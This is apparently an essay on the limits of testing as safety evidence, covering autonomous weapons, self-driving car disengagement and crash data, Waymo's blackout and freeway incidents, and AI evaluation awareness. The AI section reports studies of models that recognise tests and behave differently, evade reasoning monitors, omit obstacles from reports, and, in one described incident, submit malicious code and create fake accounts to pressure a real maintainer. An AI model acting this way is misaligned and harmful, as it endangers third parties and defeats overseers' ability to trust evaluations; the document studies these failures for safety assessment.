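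The ICRC and the Pentagon's testers agree more than the diplomacy suggests, because the ICRC's rule would allow a weapon with predictable effects and the testers also want to predict behaviour. They disagree about a weapon that nobody can explain but that has an excellent record. The case for accepting such a weapon is strongest when conditions are narrow and stable, which they rarely are in combat. But being able to explain a weapon is not enough reason to approve it. A landmine, for example, is easy to explain, and the explanation shows that it can't distinguish a soldier from a child.

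States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's expert group had a mandate to draft elements of an agreement and report to the review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

A stricter testing standard would also need people to enforce it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The order did not end operational testing, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves, but it left fewer people outside them to ask whether the tests resembled the war the services were preparing for.

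## What self-driving cars' disengagements and crash records show

Weapons testers have to imitate the conditions of war, but companies can test self-driving cars on the same public roads where the cars will later carry passengers. These tests have produced public records of crashes and of disengagements, in which the car hands control to its human driver or the driver takes it.

### What companies had to report

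In early testing, a company employee called a safety driver sits at the wheel and watches the road. Sometimes the car detects a fault or a dangerous situation and hands over control. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) call this a passive disengagement in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. In an active disengagement, the driver takes over even though the car has detected no problem.

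From 2014, California required every company testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report each year how often safety drivers took control because of a technical failure or other concern. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, explains that the reports also described where and in what conditions this happened. The reports excluded simulations, private roads and driving in other states.

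The disengagement reports also excluded cars operating under a deployment permit, which a company needs to run a commercial service. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, holds such a permit. The California State Assembly puts Waymo's mileage from 2023 onwards at 61.5 million. The company's latest annual disengagement report covers 3.3 million miles, so the reports left out most of its driving.

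The last published reports run from December 2024 to November 2025, when permit holders drove more than 9 million test miles. Nearly half of those miles were driverless, with no safety driver to take over. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers*, from a campaign group critical of the industry, gives totals for three companies:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per million miles |
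|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 16 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 52 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1,549 |

At face value, Zoox's cars were three times as good as Waymo's, and Nuro's became three times as bad within a year, down from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024. The gap between Zoox and Waymo is too large to be luck, because at Waymo's rate Zoox would have recorded about 63 disengagements instead of 20.

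But the companies may have been counting different things. The Robot Report noted that each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement in the 2023 figures. One might count every time a driver took the wheel, while another might count only the times its engineers later judged necessary. The California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

For 2019, Claims Journal (2020) reported 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 12,221 for Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, and noted that the companies themselves questioned the value of the data. Cruise later lost its permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. Its cars and software had changed by then, so the 2019 figure may have been accurate. But anyone who read the similar rates as a sign of equal safety had little warning of how differently the two companies would fare.

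### Why the disengagement rate does not measure safety

Zhao and colleagues object that the disengagement rate depends on the safety driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over because the ride is uncomfortable, or when the car meets an unfamiliar traffic pattern that it would have handled. A dangerous moment may also go unrecorded if neither the car nor the driver detected it and no collision followed.

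An assessor could correct for these errors if they stayed constant, but they change as the car improves. A driver who rarely has to intervene pays less attention and trusts the car more, so is less likely to step in when needed. Suppose a car gets into 100 dangerous situations per million miles and its driver intervenes in 90 of them. After an update, it gets into 80, but the driver is less attentive and intervenes in 48. The disengagement rate has fallen by almost half, while the number of dangerous situations without an intervention has risen from 10 to 32.

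The rate also depends on where the car drives. Zhao and colleagues note more generally that failure rates vary with weather, road works, traffic and season. Suppose a car disengages 100 times per million miles downtown and 10 times in the suburbs. If the company moves from 80% downtown driving to 20%, its overall rate drops from 82 to 28 with the same software. Some companies have deliberately chosen harder roads. In an early report on the California figures, The Robot Report quoted one that chose its test roads because "by doing so we get better faster". Ranking companies by disengagement rate would penalise that company for testing on difficult roads.

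Once investors and the public treat the disengagement rate as a safety score, companies have a reason to lower it even without making their cars safer. They can define fewer events as disengagements or choose easier roads. They can also encourage safety drivers to wait longer before intervening, which would put other road users at risk.

A company's own rate can fall for years under the same definition and on the same roads. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Banerjee and colleagues that found such a decline over three years of road tests. But a falling trend averages over many software updates, some of which may have made the car worse. The version about to carry passengers is the newest, so it has the least data. A statistical model fitted to the trend will keep predicting improvement until failures start occurring sooner than expected.

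The disengagement rate could take a long time to reveal a new fault if the fault is rare. Suppose a car disengages 50 times per million miles, and an update makes one lethal mistake ten times as common, from once in 10 million miles to once in a million. Even if the driver catches every instance, the disengagement rate rises only from 50 to 50.9. To use the trend as evidence of safety, a company would need a sound argument that every update makes the car safer. Zhao and colleagues write that nobody has yet produced such an argument and that doing so may be infeasible, though limits on how the car's machine-learning components are trained might help.

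### What the reports are good for

Disengagements are far more frequent than serious crashes, and many are near misses. An engineer who investigates a near miss may find a fault before it injures anybody. Near misses can also show that a car is far from its safety target even though it has never crashed. For both purposes, an account of what happened in each disengagement is more useful than the yearly total.

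Disengagement totals do help with planning. Zhao and colleagues took models that software engineers use to track debugging and fitted them to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data. After they adjusted the models for their past errors, the models predicted future disengagements well. A company could use such forecasts to decide how much road testing to schedule, since a mistake in that decision would mostly cost money.

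Zhao and colleagues suggest that these forecasts might support a safety claim if used as a starting belief and updated with later evidence. Someone would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangerous moments that everyone missed. The forecasts would also have to be reliable at high confidence, so that events forecast with 99% confidence happened about 99% of the time. Researchers have rarely checked such models at that level.

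### What California collects instead

In April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with new measures that include system failures, immobilisations and hard braking (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Some of the new rules took effect immediately, and the state is phasing in the rest.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they covered every deactivation of the automated mode, including routine and precautionary ones. A system failure is a narrower category, limited to malfunctions or degradations that prevent the system from driving reliably. During testing, a company reports a system failure only if the test driver takes over in response. According to California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the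 Modified Regulatory Text*, commenters on the draft rules had asked for this change, partly to spare companies from having to report harmless events.

An immobilisation occurs when a driverless car stops and needs somebody to intervene, for instance by getting in and driving. Under the definition that the DMV proposed in February, a car brakes hard if it slows by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour), with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more.

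Instruments can measure braking, so companies have less room to decide what counts. The figure still needs interpretation, since braking hard is the right response to a child running into the road, and a car that drives into a barrier without slowing records no braking. Companies have more room to decide what counts as a system failure. If the software misreads a road sign while every component works as designed, a company might not regard this as a malfunction. During testing, the count also depends on the driver noticing the problem and taking over.

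The most useful change may be that companies must now report their mileage in commercial service as well as in testing. Calculating a crash rate requires counts of both crashes and miles driven, and most companies have kept their mileage private.

The new rules also require a company to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to run a commercial service with ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a given failure show only that it happens less than about once in 17,000 miles. The distance is little more than 1% of the 3.9 million injury-free miles that RAND calculated a fleet would need to show that it matches human drivers. These minimums can screen out cars that fail often, but they can't establish that a car is safe, so the company must also prepare a safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

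### Crash records from cars without drivers

When nobody sits at the wheel, the car's crash record no longer depends partly on a safety driver's vigilance. Crashes also measure harm more directly than disengagements, which may be harmless. But it is hard to estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same places.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, describes how Waymo compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. The human rate is the number of crashes in police records divided by the number of miles people drive, with both restricted to the vehicle types, road types and locations that match Waymo's driving.

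By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, and the company calculated that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, or 87 fewer, which implies six or seven such crashes where human drivers would have had about 94. It reports 86% fewer crashes that injured cyclists, or 56 fewer.

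The statistical margin of error on the 82% figure is about three points either way, so an error in the human benchmark is a bigger concern than chance. But the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high to account for the whole difference.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, also found a large reduction in crashes when it compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile, counting only those that a person would typically report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the institute's figure for injury crashes as 81% fewer, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

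The institute still had reservations about the data. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the institute's researchers discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or were not crashes. Waymo was also the only major robotaxi company that volunteered its driverless mileage. The study therefore doesn't cover Waymo's competitors, and a company with a poor record could avoid comparison by keeping its mileage secret.

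The choice of human benchmark also matters, as Loupia cautions in reporting Waymo's figures. The institute's president, David Harkey, pointed out that human drivers can be drunk, drowsy or distracted. Crashes by such drivers raise the human average, so a car can beat the average without being safer than a sober, attentive driver. The average is still a reasonable comparison for a regulator who wants to know whether robotaxis would reduce injuries on today's roads, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a careful friend might want a comparison with careful drivers.

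The results also varied by city:

| City | Waymo's crash rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 35% lower |
| Austin | 4% higher |

The institute warned that the Austin sample was small. But even without Austin, the difference between Phoenix and San Francisco shows that the overall 68% depends on where Waymo drove. The car may do better in Phoenix, human drivers may do worse there, or the police may record crashes differently. A company planning to enter a new city can't tell from the overall figure what result to expect there.

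Crash records also combine many versions of the software, a weakness they share with disengagement trends. Waymo's cars had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the next 10 million miles would produce about 14 such crashes instead of seven, so the change would probably show up fairly soon in a large fleet's records. Deaths are much rarer, so an update that doubled their rate could go unnoticed for much longer.

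Within these limits, Waymo's record supports the claim that its cars injured far fewer people per mile than average human drivers would have on the same streets in the same period. The record is much weaker evidence about how the cars perform during a citywide power cut or around construction closures on freeways, because it hardly covers either condition.

### Dark signals in San Francisco

In December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company says they got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent a request for an employee to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for a response added to the congestion.

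The blackout violated the assumption that trials are independent. The cars shared a limited number of people who could answer their requests, so each car's wait depended on how many other requests were pending. Suppose ten employees can each answer two requests a minute. If the fleet normally sends five requests a minute, hardly any car has to wait. If a blackout raises this to 30, the backlog grows by ten requests every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line won't get an answer for another 15 minutes.

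Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem, and the same is true of the hospital robots that call an operator for help. The problem gets worse as the fleet grows, unless the company hires more staff or reduces the requests. Waymo later said that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars, and that it was adapting them to its current scale.

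Crash statistics would also have shown little of the harm, because a car that stops and waits may avoid a collision but still hold up an ambulance. California's new count of immobilisations should capture some of these cases, though a yearly total would not show whether a hundred cars stopped on separate days or all on the same evening.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. Its crash record came overwhelmingly from other roads. In the version of that record with data through December 2025, Waymo compared its cars' crash rates with human rates for surface streets (ordinary roads with junctions and traffic lights).

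In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began driving into sections of freeway closed for construction. The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026) reports at least 13 cases, six in Phoenix in April and seven in San Francisco in May. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled 3,871 cars. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* quotes the recall notice, which gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

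Waymo later resumed the service. On 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from all California freeways, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). Waymo then suspended its driverless freeway service elsewhere too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had offered freeway rides.

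Part of the linking assumption is that tests sample the situations that arise in use, and this failed for the freeway closures. Cars approach a closed freeway lane faster than road works on a city street, so they have less time to interpret cones and signs. The surface-street miles contained no freeway closures, so nobody could estimate how the cars would behave at one by reweighting those miles or adding another 100 million on city streets.

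The construction-zone incidents on Route 101 also contradict the assumption that the failures being counted include the dangerous ones. Waymo said the incidents involved no collisions or injuries, so they don't add to its count of injury crashes. The DMV considered them dangerous because people and equipment were in the closed lanes. A car may enter closed lanes at speed 13 times without hitting anybody and still kill a worker the next time.

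The entries were not independent either. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on the same day, and all three on 5 November were in the same closure. If one car mishandles a closure, the next car running the same software probably will too. The 13 spring cases may therefore represent only a few distinct situations, which makes it harder to judge how many kinds of closure the software can't handle.

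KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports the DMV's statement that the November incidents came after restrictions and corrective actions prompted by similar incidents on 18 May. Weeks without an entry after the recall would not have shown that the new software had fixed the problem, because the cars might have met few closures or only easy ones. The number of closures they passed correctly would have been more informative than the number of miles they drove.

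That number would also help in judging how serious the problem was. People drive into closed lanes too, and none of the published figures compares their rate with Waymo's. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but outsiders can't test that description without a count of closures. The DMV restricted Waymo because the incidents kept recurring and could harm workers, which was a defensible reason even without a rate. It did not restrict Waymo's service on city streets, where the crash record is good evidence.

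Before it lifts the ban, the DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on freeways. By the rule of three, showing that a car enters fewer than one closure in a thousand would take about 3,000 closures without an error, and those closures would have to vary in layout, lighting and signs. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists at the wheel. If a specialist stops a car from entering a closed lane, Waymo's engineers can examine that closure and build more tests like it.

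## When an AI model can tell a test from real use

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Further laboratory tests would have kept giving clean results. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the cars' exhaust on ordinary roads.

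Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but a language model might come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Its training data includes a great deal about tests, and its training rewards good behaviour in situations that resemble them, which could lead to this difference. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test, whether or not its output mentions this. When a model acts on this ability, its behaviour in real use can differ from its behaviour in the test because it is no longer being tested.

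### Two failure rates for one model

Let θₜ be the rate at which a model does something harmful when it takes a situation for a test, and θᵤ the rate when it takes the situation for real use. If it recognises a share a of the tests, then

failure rate in tests = a × θₜ + (1 − a) × θᵤ

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is θᵤ. When a is 1, θᵤ drops out of the formula. A model that would do harm half the time in use is then as likely to pass a million tests as one that would never do harm. The hospital robot's perfect record was similarly limited, because it came from a building without glass doors.

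When the model misses some of the tests, only those tests give evidence about θᵤ. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the bounds at 95% confidence are:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Tests it takes for real use | Upper bound on θᵤ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 99% | 100 | 3% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 26% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

This is Bishop and Povyakalo's correction for a mismatch between testing and use, with a density ratio of 1/(1 − a). An engineer can count glass doors, but testers can't directly observe whether a model has classified a situation as a test or as real use, so they don't know which row of the table applies. The tests that a model fails to recognise may also be mostly routine ones, because a request to tidy a spreadsheet easily passes for real work, while a scene that offers a perfect opportunity for sabotage looks staged. The bound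 might then apply to tasks like tidying spreadsheets but not to opportunities for sabotage.

More varied tests don't help if the model recognises them all. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is in a test. Everything the testers see depends on that policy, so they can learn no more about the model's safety from all their benchmarks and red-team campaigns than from knowing which policy it chose. If the model has only two policies, to act as usual or to act well, the tests supply on average at most one bit of information, as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question. They supply none if safe and unsafe models both choose to act well.

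### How often models recognise a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on chats.

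These scores show that models could often tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question while working, and the two can differ widely. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured both for Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. During simulated hacking challenges, the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of whether it would respect its limits) in 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified such a test as at least part of the purpose. Either figure may differ from the share *a* in the formula, because a model may act on a suspicion it never writes down, and a question may prompt a suspicion it didn't have before.

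AI models appear to be recognizing tests more often. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, a report on the model's safety tests, found more signs that the model knew when it was being tested, according to extracts in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked its work.

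An unchanged score is less reassuring when the newer model recognises more of the tests. Suppose two models each misbehave in 2% of tests, and never in a test they recognise. If the older model recognises half the tests, its rate of misbehaviour in unrecognised tests (θᵤ) is 4%. If the newer one recognises 80%, its θᵤ is 10%. An assessor who sees only the two scores can't rule out such an increase.

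The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning in some tests. Researchers mostly estimate evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's reasoning mentions a test, and this finding weakens that measure. A low count would be weaker evidence that the model hadn't recognised a test if its reasoning left out more of what drives its behaviour.

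### Experiments that changed what a model recognised

A model that suspects a test and behaves well might have behaved well anyway. To find out whether recognising a test affects behaviour, researchers have to change whether the model recognises it and keep the rest of the task the same.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a collaboration between OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research to train models not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from a user. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% after the training. But the models often mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the models took covert actions less often if it showed awareness of a test and more often if it showed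 unawareness. The researchers therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the reduction. The training may have lowered θᵤ much less than the measured drop suggests.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, building a model whose two rates they knew were different. They trained it to add type hints (notes on what kind of data a function handles) to its Python code more often in tests than in real use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. When they then added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it worked, it wrote code as though it were in real use, even when the cue was present.

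The researchers derived the pattern from the model before its special training, so they did not need an example of a model that behaves differently in tests and in use. This suggests that testers could sometimes measure something close to θᵤ in a laboratory. But Hua, Qin and colleagues knew what the model would do in use because they had trained it to do so. Nobody has that knowledge about an ordinary model, so testers could not check their results against it. The technique also requires access to the model's internals, which most outside evaluators lack.

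### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

Other evidence suggests that bad behaviour in a test can carry over to the real world. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but the testers had left its internet access on. They had also switched off the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

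In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. The model had referred to the people involved as "personas", which suggested it thought they were part of the exercise. If that belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have stopped it.

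Järviniemi and colleagues at the institute tested this by replaying the run from just before the model submitted the code. When a task is too long for a model's context window, the model continues from a summary of its earlier work. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator in place of the internet. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

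With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 runs in 25, whereas facts about the victim had no effect on the attacks. Three in 25 is still a poor result for a direct prohibition, and with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

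So Mythos 5 does not seem to have needed to believe that the target was simulated in order to attack it, and a tester who saw the attack in a simulation would have been right to expect it elsewhere. But the replay was also a simulation, and the model might have doubted the edited summary. Its answers to the direct questions count against that explanation but don't rule it out, because answering a question is a different situation from being hours into a difficult task.

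Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. Testing a model by asking it what would be wrong can therefore give a misleadingly good result, even if the model does not recognize that it is being tested. However, when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

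Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 made more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain the errors.

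The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning, probably in favour of finishing the task. If so, the two-rate formula partly reverses cause and effect for this model. The formula takes the model's judgement of whether a situation is real as given and treats its behaviour as depending on that judgement. But a model already inclined to attack may conclude that nothing is real because that conclusion permits the attack. It could reach the same conclusion in real use, where it would be false. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model's output describes the situation as simulated.

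### Why newer models attacked less

The institute then tested eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which offered a way to attack somebody outside the exercise. This table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to such a person, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it did not:

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for not doing so |
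|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

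Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the models' greater suspicion of being tested might explain it instead. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right.

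Suppose Mythos 5.1 still attacked in 60% of the runs that it took for ordinary challenges, and never in those that it took for alignment tests. For test awareness alone to explain the 0.3% attack rate, the model would have to recognise 99.5% of the runs as tests. If it recognised 80%, it would attack in 12%. So some of the improvement should be real unless the model recognised nearly every test. But this assumes that recognition is equally likely in every run. If the model suspects a test specifically when a tempting target appears, it could miss many of the tests and still recognise nearly all the ones in which it would have attacked.

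Mythos 5's own result is easier to interpret because the model almost never mentioned an alignment test while working. Its 60% may be close to the figure for similar challenges that were not alignment tests, with the safeguards off. Evaluation awareness therefore gives much more reason to doubt good results than bad ones.

A model that suspects its surroundings are fake may think nobody can be hurt and attack more freely than it would in real use. The test then overstates the danger, whereas a model's suspicion that its alignment is being tested can make the test understate it. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. Its attacks still broke the rules of the exercise, but they may not show what it would do to a real person. The researchers left it out of the replay because it recognised the simulation so often.

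More realistic tests would reduce both problems, but they can put people at risk. The July test exposed real people to an attack because the internet connection was real, and Anthropic notes that the institute no longer enables such access by default. A simulation is safer, but it gives the model more chances to notice that it is being tested.

### Limited capability as a ground for assurance

If a model is incapable of the harmful act, θₜ and θᵤ are both zero, so an assessor does not need to know whether the model classifies a situation as a test or as real use. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. A red team first works out how a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing restrained it. The team then designs easier stand-in tasks that any model able to carry out the full plan could also do, and shows that the model being assessed fails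 them.

A model might fail deliberately, so the argument also requires developers to train the model on the stand-in tasks, for instance with human demonstrations, and show that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues regard failure after such training as strong evidence of inability, at least for the approaches that the demonstrations cover. Training can bring out an ability that the model would not otherwise have shown, which gives an inability argument an advantage over a clean behavioural record. The argument still depends on the red team having thought of the right plans, and developers would have to show that nothing users later add to the model makes up for the abilities it lacks.

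An outside review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, based much of its reasoning on the models' capabilities. In the report, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed. It based the second claim on its experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it had trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. One limitation it listed was that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

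The reviewers came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than good safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on an internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but made no redactions.

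The two parts of that judgement are consistent. If a smoke alarm might be broken, its silence is weak evidence that there is no fire. A householder can still be confident that an empty concrete shed isn't burning, because there is nothing in it to burn, but only until somebody fills it with timber.

The institute's table contains a small example of this. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, which looks as good as Opus 5.5's result, but it stopped mainly because of practical obstacles that a more able successor may get past. OpenAI's next two models in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, tried to deliver attacks in 7% and 32% of runs, and Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain the rise. An assessor who recorded only GPT-5.5's zero would have had no warning of the rise.

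How long an inability argument lasts depends on the pace of progress, which has increased. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this pace with access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A model that would have taken a year to reach some dangerous ability at the old pace would take six months at the new one, or four to nine months across that range. An assessor who reviews the argument once a year could therefore rely on it for months after it stopped being true.

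The margin is also getting harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report this difficulty for the abilities most relevant to AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the danger from automating such research with the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

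Better models may also be better at recognising tests, so behavioural evidence can weaken just as the inability argument stops holding. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to game alignment benchmarks.

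Clymer and colleagues expected developers to turn next to control arguments, which hold that a capable model can't get past the restrictions around it, and later to arguments that the model is trustworthy even though it could do harm. A trustworthiness argument has to show that the model isn't just behaving well until it gets a good opportunity to misbehave. In 2024, they thought that showing this would probably take fundamental advances in research.

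## What evidence about a system's design can add

Suppose the hospital robot's motor and gears cannot drive it faster than one metre per second. An engineer who knows this can predict its top speed in a corridor where nobody has tested it, because the same motor and gears limit it everywhere. A record of 3,000 trips below one metre per second would support the same prediction only with a linking assumption.

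The engineer also relies on an assumption, that only the motor moves the robot. If the second hospital has a steep ramp, the robot might roll down faster than the motor could drive it.

An argument from design therefore needs a class of situations and a reason why the system cannot fail in any of them while certain assumptions hold. Such a reason sets θ, the failure rate in each kind of situation, to zero for the whole class, including situations that the tests never sampled. If the reasoning is correct,

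failure rate in use ≤ share of use that falls outside the class or breaks an assumption

If 2% of trips in the second hospital include a ramp, the robot breaks its speed limit on at most 2% of trips. Somebody still has to measure that share, but finding the ramps on a floor plan is easier than listing everything that might make a robot speed.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe how engineers build such an argument for conventional software. The engineers first show that a system meeting its requirements would be safe in its environment. Then they check that the specifications capture the requirements, that the program matches the specifications, and that any code beyond what the requirements call for does no unacceptable harm. This last property, called "innocuity", matters when, for example, a programmer needs a few mathematical functions and installs a whole library. Bloomfield and Rushby add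 that working out what the requirements assume about the environment is often the hardest and most error-prone part.

### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket swerved off course less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence and broke up. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that engineers had reused from Ariane 4, where it had worked well.

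The rocket had two identical units for measuring its orientation and movement, one active and one in reserve. Each ran a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off and then kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped in its last seconds, which happened once, in 1989. On Ariane 5 the routine had no use after lift-off.

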